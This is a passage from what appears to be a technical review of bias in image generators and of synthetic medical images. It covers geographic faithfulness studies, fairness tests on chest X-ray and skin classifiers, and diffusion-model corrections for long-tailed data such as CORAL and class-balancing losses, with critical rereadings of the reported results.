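| GPT-Image-1 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The gap between the Global North and the Global South is 0.04 or 0.05 in every model. GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, both from 2025, depict the Global South about as faithfully as the two open models from 2024 depict the Global North. The Global South average combines very different scores, including high ones for China. The Global North group had only five countries, all Western. Some of the gap could also come from the language models that wrote the expected details, if those details are more accurate for Western customs.

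The score's correlation with people's judgements of faithfulness is 0.47, fairly close to the 0.58 correlation between one person's judgements and another's. CLIPScore and similar measures barely correlate with people's judgements. They can give high scores to stereotypes or literal mistakes, such as elephants in a picture of an Indonesian hand game called "elephant, ant, man". Studies that rely on these measures could therefore report progress when the pictures have only become more stereotyped.

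Diversity may have declined in some open models. Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, generated 160,000 pictures of ten subjects in 16 countries with four models released between 2022 and 2024. A vision-language model answered questions about each picture, such as what material a house was made of. For a question with $K$ possible answers, the diversity score is

$$\frac{e^{H}-1}{K-1},$$

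where $H$ is the entropy of the answers. The score is 0 if every picture gives the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. For the appearance of the main object, Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged 0.51, Stable Diffusion 3 0.45, FLUX.1 dev 0.42 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 0.40. GeoDE's real photographs scored 0.60.

*GeoDiv* also found that, across the four models, images of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, averaging 2.3 on a five-point scale of affluence, while those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.5. FLUX.1 dev showed a smaller difference because it made nearly everything look new. Its images averaged 4.7 out of 5 for upkeep, with very little variation. Showing well-kept houses in every country is more flattering to poor countries, but it still hides how varied their houses are.

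Basu and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.27) between a country's economic output and their combined diversity score for pictures of it. Economic output correlates strongly with a country's number of training images, so if a shortage of training images caused low diversity, pictures of rich countries should be the most varied. With only 16 countries, the correlation is hard to distinguish from no relationship, but it doesn't support the simple density explanation.

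For rare objects, some newer systems can make up for missing training data by searching for information. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) compared generators on prompts they could handle from training alone and prompts that needed outside knowledge. Models with similar scores on standard prompts differed by nearly 40 points on the second kind. GPT-Image-2 scored only 0.1 points lower on the second kind than on the first, which the paper attributes to live search behind its interface. Google's Nano Banana Pro also searches, but according to *Gen-Searcher* (2026), it often gets visual details wrong because it searches text and not images. Neither paper breaks these results down by country.

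Commercial systems can also introduce bias outside the image model, because some rewrite a user's prompt before generating a picture. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) identifies this rewriting as a source of cultural bias. It also found that refusals in some systems varied with the topic and the part of the world in the prompt, while Imagen 3 refused no prompts. More training photographs of a country would not correct a biased rewrite or an unwarranted refusal.

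## Medical images and classifiers trained on synthetic data

Image classifiers can find disease in X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin, but they need many labelled examples, and every collection has too few images of some diseases and some groups of patients. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh, 2026) used a standard set of skin-lesion images with 5,364 ordinary moles for training and only 92 dermatofibromas, a kind of benign nodule. The set belongs to the ISIC collection, in which more than 70 per cent of the images show light skin and fewer than 8 per cent dark skin, according to *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026). Privacy rules and the cost of expert labels make it hard to collect more images, so many researchers generate extra ones and add them to the real ones, a practice called augmentation.

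The generator, however, usually learns from the same uneven collections. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, call this the imbalanced generator problem. Their training set had 62,094 chest X-rays, but the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47 to 92 images each, from 26 to 48 patients. If the generator's images of such a group are less accurate, a classifier trained on them learns from distorted examples of the patients that augmentation is meant to help.

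Generating equal numbers of images for each group does not solve this. Suppose a generator makes $n$ images of each sex, half labelled sick and half healthy, but a fraction $e$ of them show the opposite of their label. The average difference between "sick" and "healthy" images then shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$, while the random variation stays about the same. For learning that difference, the images are worth roughly

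$$n\,(1-2e)^2$$

correctly labelled ones. With 1,000 images of each sex and error rates of 10 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women, the men's images are worth 640 and the women's 160. Four times as many images of women would make up for random errors like these. They would not help if the generator always drew a disease in women the way it looks in men.

### Reconstructing light and dark skin

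*Are generative models fair?*, a 2025 study, tested how the mix of skin tones in the training images affects a variational autoencoder's (VAE's) ability to reconstruct pictures of skin. It used Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 pictures of skin conditions labeled on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type 1 (lightest) to type 6 (darkest). The researchers trained the same VAE separately on 1,668 photographs of light skin (types 1 and 2), on 1,668 of dark skin (types 5 and 6), and on an equal mix of the two. They measured the squared error of its reconstructions on 500 new photographs of each group, and repeated the procedure ten times.

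The error for each group fell as that group's share of the training set rose, as the density explanation predicts. But errors were still larger for dark skin when the two groups had equal shares. A VAE trained only on light skin also reconstructed dark skin less accurately than one trained only on dark skin reconstructed light skin.

Factors other than skin tone could explain the remaining gap. The light-skinned examples in the paper show clearly outlined lesions, while the dark-skinned ones show diffuse rashes, which are probably harder to reconstruct. The mix of specific diagnoses also differed considerably between the groups. Squared error depends on a photograph's contrast, so comparing the same group across training sets is safer than comparing the two groups.

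The equal mix may not have been quite equal either. After setting the test images aside, the researchers sampled with replacement from about 7,250 photographs of light skin but only 1,668 of dark skin. If a photograph could occur more than once within a training set, the equal mix contained about 790 different photographs of light skin and 660 of dark skin.

The spread that a VAE's encoder gives each code can also serve as a measure of uncertainty. This spread was similar for both skin-tone groups under all three training sets, even when the VAE had never seen dark skin, so it was not a useful warning signal. It fell for both groups as the training set included more dark skin. One likely reason is that the spread describes how precisely the encoder places an image among the codes. The encoder can place an unfamiliar image precisely at a code that the decoder turns into the wrong picture.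 A developer would therefore need labelled photographs of each group to find the problem.

### The chest X-ray test

Jung and colleagues introduced the DQA score for differences in measured quality between groups. In the supplement to *Assessing the Reliability of Image Quality Metrics and Mitigating Quality Bias*, they also tested whether such differences carry over to a classifier. The real data were 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with 14 diseases and a class for no findings. A text-to-image model trained on captioned medical images generated 1,000 X-rays for each sex and class, or 30,000 in all. They then trained a ResNet-50 classifier with and without these synthetic images.

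They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. On the percentage scale used here, guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. With $C$ for the set of classes, the average gap between the sexes is

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\big|\mathrm{AUC}_c^{\mathrm{male}}-\mathrm{AUC}_c^{\mathrm{female}}\big|,$$

and the largest gap is the biggest of these differences.

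To test the effect of image quality, Jung and colleagues also picked two subsets of 200 images per sex and class. In one, the men's and women's images were about equally far from real X-rays (a DQA of 0.09). In the other, the distances differed strongly (0.55).

| Training data | Overall AUC | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 83.10 ± 0.13 | 2.40 ± 0.36 | 7.08 ± 1.82 |
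| Plus all 30,000 generated images | 85.35 ± 0.12 | 2.45 ± 0.35 | 8.13 ± 2.04 |
| Plus 6,000 of equal quality | 85.27 ± 0.12 | 2.16 ± 0.36 | 6.98 ± 2.54 |
| Plus 6,000 of unequal quality | 85.54 ± 0.12 | 2.62 ± 0.39 | 8.93 ± 2.46 |

The rise in overall AUC is far larger than the reported error, so the generated images did improve the classifier. The changes in the gaps are mostly within the error. Adding all the images raised the average gap by 0.05, but each figure is uncertain by about 0.35. The two subsets differ by 0.46 on the average gap and 1.95 on the largest, which is less than the combined errors of about 0.53 and 3.5 if the measurements are independent. These results do not support Jung and colleagues' conclusion that full augmentation worsened fairness.

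The difference between the men's and women's AUC, a simpler measure, halved from 0.82 to 0.41. The men's AUC rose from 72.78 to 78.12 and the women's from 71.96 to 77.71. The change in the difference is also within the error. The average gap can rise while this difference falls because the average gap ignores which sex does better on each disease. Random error also raises the average gap. If the classifier were equally good for both sexes, and each disease's measured difference had a random error of 3 points, the average gap would still be about 2.4.

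The comparison between the two subsets is the fairest test of quality because they are the same size. The gaps were smaller after training on images of equal quality, which fits the theory. Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 images per sex and class and a sampling method that reduces the quality gap. The average gap was 2.52 without this method and between 2.17 and 2.31 with it. Like the difference between the subsets, this difference was in the expected direction but within the error. These results don't establish that unequal image quality made the classifier less fair, but they justify a larger experiment that compares classifiers on the same patients and repeats the selection of images many times.

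Most of the benefit came from the first few thousand images. The uncorrected set of 3,000 raised the overall AUC to 85.21, almost as high as the full set of 30,000 raised it. Generating more images of everyone would probably have helped little.

### Training on synthetic images first

Other experiments found clearer benefits for small groups, mostly when the classifier trained on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) tested this with generated chest X-rays. Classifiers trained this way did better in seven of eight groups defined by sex and race on one set of real X-rays, and in all eight on another. The gap between groups can stay the same even when every group improves. For groups defined by sex and age, the method gave the smallest gap on three of four test sets.

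The order of training mattered a great deal in a study of COVID-19 on chest CT scans. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) generated 40,000 image slices, divided equally among ten groups by sex and age, with and without the disease. They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

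| Training data | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| The same, mixed with 40,000 synthetic slices | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices first, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Training the classifier on a mix of the same synthetic slices and only 500 real ones made it worse than training it on the real ones alone. The synthetic images outnumbered the real ones by 80 to 1, so their flaws dominated the training data. When the classifier trains on the real images last, it can correct some of what it learned from the synthetic ones.

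The paper describes the last row of the table as a hundredfold reduction in real data, but that excludes the 62,829 real slices used to train the generator. The description of the data also suggests that the generator trained on some of the patients whose scans were later used to test the classifiers. If so, the synthetic images could have given the classifiers information about the test patients, and the true benefit would be smaller.

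### FairGen's preference training

A different approach is to improve the generator for small groups before using its images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairGen*, adapted Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, to three kinds of medical image:

| Images | Training set | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 2,150 from Fitzpatrick17k, five conditions | Light, medium and dark skin |
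| Chest X-rays | 14,222 from two collections, five classes | Women and men |
| Brain MRI | 1,234 slices from 150 people, with or without dementia | Under 75, and 75 or over |

FairGen trains the network more often on rare combinations of group and disease. It also adds a penalty, printed as the squared distance between the noise predictions for different classes. Minimising this distance would draw the predictions together, although Li and colleagues say the penalty keeps the classes distinct.

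The more unusual part uses doctors' judgements. A physician reads a prompt such as "Age above 75, Demented" and chooses which of two generated images fits it better. For dementia, physicians preferred images with widened grooves and a shrunken cortex over images that merely looked like an old brain. A reward model $r_\phi$ learns to predict these choices, and the diffusion model then trains on the same pairs. Let $x^w$ be the preferred image, $x^l$ the rejected one, and $e^w$ and $e^l$ the squared errors of the network's noise predictions for them. Combining the paper's equations gives the loss

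$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\lambda\big[r_\phi(x^w)-r_\phi(x^l)-\beta\,(e^w-e^l)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Training changes only the two errors. The loss falls when the network predicts the noise more accurately for preferred images than for rejected ones, which makes images like the preferred ones more likely when it generates.

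Compared with ordinary Stable Diffusion trained on the same data, FairGen lowered overall FID by 10.1 per cent for skin, 13.0 per cent for X-rays and 3.0 per cent for MRI. The variance of FID across groups fell from 862.2 to 317.3 for skin, from 11.8 to 4.0 for X-rays and from 16.5 to 2.0 for MRI. For skin, the standard deviation therefore fell from about 29 points to 18, which is still a large difference between groups. Part of this difference may be measurement error, because only about 230 of the skin photographs show dark skin and FID is unreliable with so few reference images.

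Li and colleagues then added the images to the training data of a transformer-based classifier. These are the results for skin:

| Measure | Real images only | Plus Stable Diffusion images | Plus FairGen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance adjusted for group differences (higher is better) | 5.11 | 3.76 | 15.47 |
| Demographic parity gap (lower is better) | 18.22 | 25.04 | 4.51 |
| Equal opportunity gap (lower is better) | 7.56 | 8.19 | 2.70 |
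| Range of accuracy across groups, normalised (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The demographic parity gap measures how differently the classifier assigns diagnoses across groups, and the equal opportunity gap measures how much its detection rate for true cases differs between them. Images from ordinary Stable Diffusion made all four measures worse, as expected from an imbalanced generator. On X-rays, the same kind of images improved all four, so they do not always cause harm.

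The paper reports a headline fairness improvement of 95.9 per cent for skin images. This figure matches the average of the four percentage changes in the table, the first of which is a threefold rise counted as 203 per cent, so it does not mean that 95.9 per cent of the unfairness disappeared. The other three measures improved by 42 to 75 per cent. The same calculation reproduces the headline figures of 80.0 per cent for X-rays and 35.2 per cent for MRI. On MRI, an earlier method, FairDiffusion, had the best adjusted performance, ahead of FairGen.

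The gains also cannot be credited to the images alone, because FairGen's classifier gives more weight to groups on which it is less accurate, in inverse proportion to its accuracy. If it is right for 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another, errors on the second group count a third more. This weighting could narrow the gaps without any generated images. Training one classifier with only the weighting and another with only the synthetic images would separate the two effects.

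In a small blind review, experts compared 20 pairs of real and generated images for each image type and chose the one that better showed the disease. They chose the generated image in 85 per cent of pairs for skin, 55 per cent for X-rays and 25 per cent for MRI. The MRI result suggests that signs of dementia were often weaker in the generated images than in real ones. The skin result may mean that FairGen exaggerates textbook features, because experts would choose generated images only half the time if they perfectly matched the real distribution. A classifier trained on such exaggerated images could miss milder cases. The review gives no separate results for dark skin.

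### FID and clinical accuracy

FID compares features of whole images, but a diagnosis can depend on a small detail. On a chest X-ray 35 centimetres square, a nodule one centimetre wide covers less than a thousandth of the area. A generator could leave the nodule out of every image labelled "nodule" and hardly change its FID. In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) altered brain scans and found that nearly all the common scores barely responded to local changes such as distorted tumour boundaries. The scores also ranked generators differently from a test of how well a separate program could outline structures in the images.

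FID may not track how useful generated scans are for training, even when it is computed only on the area around the disease. *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity* (2026) found this when it computed FID on small squares around generated kidney tumours.

FID can still be useful for choosing synthetic training images. Kumarasinghe and colleagues generated 275,472 skin-lesion images and used 16 quality measures in turn to choose training sets from them. They scored the resulting classifiers with $F_2$, which gives more weight to finding disease than to avoiding false alarms. Choosing by FID gave the best classifier overall, with a score of 0.511, against 0.475 for images chosen at random. But the benefit varied by disease. For vascular lesions, which had 114 real training images, the score rose from 0.548 with random images to 0.680 with FID. For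 dermatofibromas, which had 92, it fell from 0.156 to 0.137, a difference that could be chance. The setting that ranked best by FID also produced the images closest to the training photographs, which is a privacy risk when those photographs show patients.

Evidence is mixed on whether FID works better with an encoder trained on medical images than with its usual general image encoder. In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (2023), encoders trained on everyday photographs ranked chest X-ray generators in the same order as radiologists did, while encoders trained on medical images gave unstable rankings. Jung and colleagues found that a network trained on everyday photographs measured men's and women's X-rays more evenly than the same network trained on chest X-rays. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) instead uses texture and shape measurements designed for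 medical images, and reports better agreement with radiologists.

In the CompDiff study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked two radiologists to rate generated X-rays separately for realism and clinical accuracy. The X-rays were of groups absent from the generators' training data. Images from CompDiff and FairDiffusion looked almost equally realistic, at 4.17 and 4.13 out of 5. On a scale from −2 to +2 for agreement with the requested findings, CompDiff scored 0.47 and FairDiffusion 0.01. Real X-rays scored only 0.75, partly because a single image cannot show a change over time that the text describes.

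Inaccurate images can harm a classifier even when they look convincing. In *Doctor Approved*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that diffusion models often depict skin diseases inaccurately and that training on those images lowers performance, so they use expert feedback to correct the generator. A simpler remedy is to have doctors reject bad images. Kumarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment in which paediatric dermatologists did this, and training on the approved images worked better than training on all the generated images or on real ones alone. The gain was largest for patients with dark skin, but the comparison included only seven of them.

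## Corrections made during training

The most direct way to improve the images of a rare group is to train on more photographs of it. Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Conditional—Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, trained the same kind of diffusion model on complete datasets and on long-tailed versions, in which each class has fewer images than the one before. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the images generated for the rarest third of the classes had an FID of 40.1 with the long-tailed set and 25.6 with the complete one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of very small photographs, the FID for the rarest classes fell from 17.45 to 8.97.

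Collecting enough photographs to balance a training set is often impractical. If 4 per cent of 70,000 portraits show group B, a developer needs 64,400 more portraits of group B to match the number of other portraits. Most corrections therefore change how training uses the existing photographs.

### Weighting a small group up to parity

The simplest correction makes both groups count equally in the training objective:

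$$L = \tfrac12 L_A + \tfrac12 L_B.$$

With 67,200 portraits of group A and 2,800 of group B, the two groups have equal total weight when each group A portrait has a weight of 1/134,400 and each group B portrait has a weight of 1/5,600. Each group B portrait then counts 24 times as much as a group A portrait. A developer can do this by multiplying group B's errors (reweighting) or by drawing its portraits more often (resampling).

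Under plain sampling, a training run that draws seven million portraits uses each one 100 times. Under balanced resampling, it uses each group B portrait 1,250 times and each group A portrait 52 times. If a network begins to copy a photograph after 1,250 uses, resampling makes it start copying group B portraits at the 100th pass through the data instead of the 1,250th. Repeating an isolated portrait also doesn't give it any new neighbours, and by Merger and Goldt's rule a model copies where neighbours are missing.

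Reweighting avoids the extra draws but makes training noisier. A batch of 128 portraits contains about five from group B, and those five supply half of the total weight. If errors vary equally in both groups, the weighted average is only as reliable as a plain average over

$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 20$$

portraits, where $w_i$ is the weight of portrait $i$. A common compromise is to sample each class in proportion to the square root of its frequency. Group B would then supply 17 per cent of the draws, and each of its portraits would count about five times as much as one of group A's.

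Experiments with resampling have had mixed results. *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tested it on CIFAR100-LT, a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 with 500 images in the most common class and five in the rarest. Balanced resampling worsened the FID from 7.38 to 10.50, and the square-root version worsened it to 9.72. Chen and colleagues got better results on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed set with 1,000 classes and larger images. They used a re-balancing factor of 0.1, presumably a partial correction, and most of their rare classes had more than five images. FID improved from 19.9 to 16.7, but recall, a measure of diversity, fell from 18.6 to 16.6 per cent, as one would expect when photographs are repeated.

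Some of the benefit of resampling comes from correcting how often each class appears, not from improving the images. *Long-Tailed Diffusion Models with Oriented Calibration* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested resampling on CIFAR10-LT, the uneven version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 aeroplanes and 50 trucks. Resampling lowered the FID from 25.31 to 16.92 without labels, but only from 10.72 to 10.20 with labels and equal numbers of images requested from every class. Uneven proportions help to explain the difference, because they can worsen the FID even when the images are perfect. Real photographs in long-tailed proportions had an FID of 26.22 against a balanced reference set, far worse than the 8.38 of the paper's corrected model, whose images were in equal proportions.

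Synthetic images can add variety that repeating real images cannot, if the generator does more than copy its training data. *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (2026) tested this with a classifier trained on photographs of 100 cats and 1,000 dogs. The classifier's average accuracy over the two classes was 54.3 per cent, and repeating the cat photographs raised it to 55.4 per cent. Adding 900 cat images from a diffusion model trained on the same 100 photographs raised it to 59.8 per cent, and adding 900 from a generator whose network does not receive the noise level raised it to 65.3 per cent. A similarity test flagged 47.1 per cent of the diffusion model's outputs as close to a training photograph, compared with 23.6 per cent of the other generator's.

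Altering the real photographs is a less demanding option. Adaptive augmentation applies random changes such as rotations and gives the network a record of them, so the network does not learn to generate rotated pictures. In Qin and colleagues' test on CIFAR100-LT, this lowered the FID from 7.38 to 6.16, slightly better than the 6.26 of their new method.

### Earlier corrections for GANs

Inclusive GAN (2020) added a second training objective to stop GANs from leaving out rare groups. For each training photograph, it found the nearest generated image and adjusted the generator to bring that image closer to the photograph. Every photograph, including those of minorities, therefore affected training.

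RepFair-GAN, from 2022, dealt with unequal shares that appeared even after training on balanced data. Its developers traced them to the discriminator, where images of one group could produce longer gradients and so have more influence on each update. They limited the length of each group's gradient $g_a$ separately:

$$g_a \leftarrow g_a\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_a\|}\right).$$

If two groups' gradients have lengths of 3 and 1, limiting gradient length to $C = 1$ makes both lengths 1. This corrects for differences in how often the groups appear, but it does not supply missing detail about a group.

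*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (Rangwani, 2024) describes three successive methods for training GANs on long-tailed datasets. The first used a classifier to check which classes the GAN was producing and pushed it to produce them in equal numbers. The second limited the growth of certain network parameters, which tended to explode when a class collapsed into a few repeated images. This method still confused classes with one another on large datasets, so the third, NoisyTwins, gave each class its own cluster of codes in StyleGAN's latent space and encouraged variety within each cluster.

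Uncorrected diffusion models soon outperformed the first two methods. In a comparison by Qin and colleagues on CIFAR10-LT, the GAN with a classifier had an FID of 32.93, the GAN with limited parameters 18.58 and an ordinary diffusion model 9.68.

### Class-Balancing Diffusion Models

Qin and colleagues' method makes the model's predictions for different classes more alike, so that rare classes can benefit from what the network has learned about common ones. For each noisy image $x_t$, the network makes its usual prediction with the correct label $y$ and a second one with another label $y'$, which the program draws at random. A penalty applies to the difference between the two predictions:

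$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\epsilon\|^2 + \tau t\Big(\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y')]\|^2 + \tfrac14\|\mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)]-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y')\|^2\Big).$$

Here $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty, and sg marks a prediction that training treats as fixed. Fixing one side at a time helps prevent the network from satisfying the penalty by ignoring the labels.

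The penalty grows with the step number $t$, so it acts mainly on very noisy images. Zhang and colleagues worked out the best prediction under a simplified version of this objective:

$$\epsilon^*(x_t,y) = \frac{1}{1+\tau t}\,\epsilon + \frac{\tau t}{1+\tau t}\,\overline{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y')},$$

where the bar marks an average over the drawn labels. With the default $\tau = 0.001$, half of the prediction at step 1,000 comes from the other labels, but only 9 per cent does at step 100. If the program draws labels in the proportions of CIFAR10-LT, 40 per cent of them are aeroplanes. The coarse layout of a truck therefore borrows heavily from aeroplanes, while its fine details borrow much less.

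In Qin and colleagues' tests, drawing all labels at the same rate to balance the classes often made the images of a rare class nearly identical. Drawing labels in the unequal proportions of the training set avoided this. On CIFAR100-LT, the version with unequal proportions lowered the FID from 7.38 to 6.26 and raised recall from 0.52 to 0.57. On the balanced CIFAR-100, it lowered the FID from 3.11 to 2.72.

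The method did not help on some larger datasets. In Chen and colleagues' tests on TinyImageNet, it worsened the FID of the rarest classes from 40.1 to 48.1 and that of the most common classes from 21.3 to 24.1. A later variant, *PD-CBDM* (2026), adds a loss based on perceptual differences between images.

### Oriented calibration

Zhang and colleagues use real images, rather than the model's own predictions, to transfer information. A heavily noised picture of a truck could have started as many different pictures, including one of a plane of the same colour. Their method sometimes trains the network to recover one of those other pictures instead of the truck.

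For each noisy image $x_t$, the program considers every clean image in the batch and draws image $z$ with probability

$$p(z) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_0^{(z)}-x_t\|^2/2\sigma_t^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\|x_0^{(j)}-x_t\|^2/2\sigma_t^2\big)},$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise. If the drawn image belongs to a class at least as common as the original one, it replaces the original as the training target. Otherwise, the target stays the same. The label does not change, so the network learns that a picture labelled "truck" may have the layout of a plane. Replacements are rare below step 500 of 1,000 and almost certain above step 800, unless the class rule forbids them. The program also draws every class equally often, because otherwise few rare images would be available to benefit.

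On CIFAR10-LT, the method lowered the overall FID from 10.72 to 6.89. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the classes in a different order of frequency. The table gives each class's FID before and after the correction.

| Class | Share in first order | FID | Share in second order | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 40.3% | 31.5 → 31.8 | 1.0% | 49.2 → 30.1 |
| Horse | 1.0% | 23.2 → 17.7 | 40.3% | 20.2 → 20.2 |
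| Ship | 0.7% | 26.3 → 21.0 | 0.4% | 39.1 → 21.4 |
| Truck | 0.4% | 23.3 → 22.8 | 1.8% | 24.9 → 14.7 |

The most common class hardly changed in either order. The rarest class improved greatly when it was ships but very little when it was trucks, so the method does not reliably help the class with the fewest images. Without the correction, scarcity also affected classes unevenly. Making aeroplanes 40 times rarer raised their FID by 18 points, while doing the same to horses raised theirs by only three.

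Other researchers got weaker results. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the method lowered the FID of the rarest TinyImageNet classes only from 40.1 to 39.7. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested it on CIFAR10-LT, the overall FID rose from 6.17 to 7.01. They used more denoising steps to generate images, and their uncorrected model was already much better, so FIDs for this dataset are comparable only within a paper.

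### DiffROP

DiffROP, which Divin Yan and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the opposite approach and pushes the classes apart. For two noisy images $x_t^i$ and $x_t^j$ with different labels, it increases the divergence between the distributions from which the model draws the next, slightly cleaner images. In outline, the objective is

$$L_{\mathrm{diff}} - \lambda \sum_{y_i \ne y_j} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t^i,y_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t^j,y_j)\big),$$

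where $L_{\mathrm{diff}}$ is the ordinary diffusion loss. Standard diffusion models use normal distributions of equal variance here, so the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means. The idea is to stop images of a rare class from drifting into a common one. Nothing in the penalty encourages variety within a class, however, so a model could separate trucks from planes while drawing the same truck every time.

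Chen and colleagues found no benefit from DiffROP on ImageNet-LT, where the final FID was 21.6 with it and 19.9 without it. Unfamiliarity with the method or a careless implementation is unlikely to explain this result, because one of them, Meng Tang, had helped develop DiffROP.

### CORAL

Rodriguez and colleagues' method, CORAL, also separates the classes, but it acts on the bottleneck features of the U-Net, where they had found rare classes overlapping with common ones. It adds a projection head, made of one linear layer followed by normalisation, that turns the bottleneck features of each noisy image $i$ into a vector $z_i$ of length 1. Generation does not use the projection head, so it takes no longer than before.

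CORAL applies a supervised contrastive loss to these vectors:

$$L_{\mathrm{con}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau_c)}{\sum_{s\ne i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_s/\tau_c)}.$$

$P(i)$ contains the other images in the batch with the same label as image $i$, and $\tau_c$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose a batch contains only two trucks and a plane, and the first truck's vector has a similarity of 0.5 with the other truck's and 0.9 with the plane's. With $\tau_c = 0.1$, the first truck contributes $\log(1+e^4) \approx 4.02$ to the loss. If the two similarities are swapped, it contributes only 0.02. Training therefore moves the vectors of images with the same label closer together and those of images with different labels further apart.

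A time-dependent weight combines this loss with the ordinary one:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{diff}} + \lambda(t)\,L_{\mathrm{con}}, \qquad \lambda(t) = w\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1-t/T}{\tau_r}\right),$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps. With the settings for CIFAR10-LT, $w = 0.01$ and $\tau_r = 0.8$, the weight is 0.035 for nearly clean images and 0.01 for pure noise. Separation matters most when an image is clear enough to show its class. Class-Balancing Diffusion Models, by contrast, apply most of their pull at high noise, so the two methods conflict less than their opposite aims suggest.

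For the rarest classes, the contrastive loss probably works mainly by pushing images of other classes away. With ordinary sampling, a batch of 128 images from CIFAR10-LT contains 0.5 trucks on average, and only about one batch in ten contains two or more. When a batch contains a single truck, the loss can't pull it towards another truck, but it still pushes images of other classes away from it.

Rodriguez and colleagues compared CORAL with an uncorrected model and the earlier methods. They also used CelebA-5, a set of celebrity portraits in five classes, the largest of which has nearly 15 times as many images as the smallest. Each cell gives FID (lower is better), then recall (higher is better).

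| Dataset (largest to smallest class) | Uncorrected | Class-Balancing | Oriented calibration | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT (100 to 1) | 6.17 / 0.52 | 5.62 / 0.57 | 7.01 / 0.54 | 5.32 / 0.59 |
| CIFAR10-LT (1,000 to 1) | 13.05 / 0.53 | 12.74 / 0.56 | 12.80 / 0.55 | 11.03 / 0.56 |
| CIFAR100-LT (100 to 1) | 7.70 / 0.50 | 6.02 / 0.56 | 6.78 / 0.54 | 5.37 / 0.59 |
| CelebA-5 | 10.28 / 0.52 | 8.74 / 0.57 | not tested | 8.12 / 0.59 |

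CORAL had the lowest FID on every dataset. When the training set contained only five truck images, CORAL's FID for trucks was about 12 per cent lower than the uncorrected model's. It was 20 and 18 per cent lower than those of the two earlier methods, so both had generated worse trucks than the uncorrected model. This didn't show in their overall scores, which were better than the uncorrected model's because the other nine classes improved enough to compensate.

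The results don't establish that CORAL works by repairing the damage from imbalance. On balanced CIFAR-10, it lowered the FID by 14 per cent, the same as on CIFAR10-LT. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the FID by 27 per cent with balanced classes and 30 per cent with long-tailed ones. CORAL may help a model make better use of labels in general, which would benefit all classes, including rare ones. The reported scores also lack margins of error, and Rodriguez and colleagues chose some of CORAL's settings based on their FID, so small advantages over other methods may not be real.

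### Conditional–unconditional alignment

Chen and colleagues argue that a supervised contrastive loss is a poor way to increase diversity, because it draws images of the same class together. A loss that pushes all images apart is also risky when the model is given their labels, because the model could greatly reduce this loss by separating the classes while leaving the images within each class alike. Their method avoids this by increasing variety when the network is given no label, then passing that variety on to the labelled predictions.

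For every noisy image, the network computes features $h_i$ without a label, scaled to length 1. An unsupervised contrastive loss pushes the features of all images in a batch $B$ apart, whatever their class:

$$L_{\mathrm{ucl}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log\frac{e^{1/\tau_u}}{e^{1/\tau_u}+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{h_i\cdot h_j/\tau_u}},$$

where $\tau_u$ plays the same role as $\tau_c$ does in CORAL. An alignment loss then makes the predictions with and without a label more alike:

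$$L_{\mathrm{al}} = \frac{t}{T}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\|^2.$$

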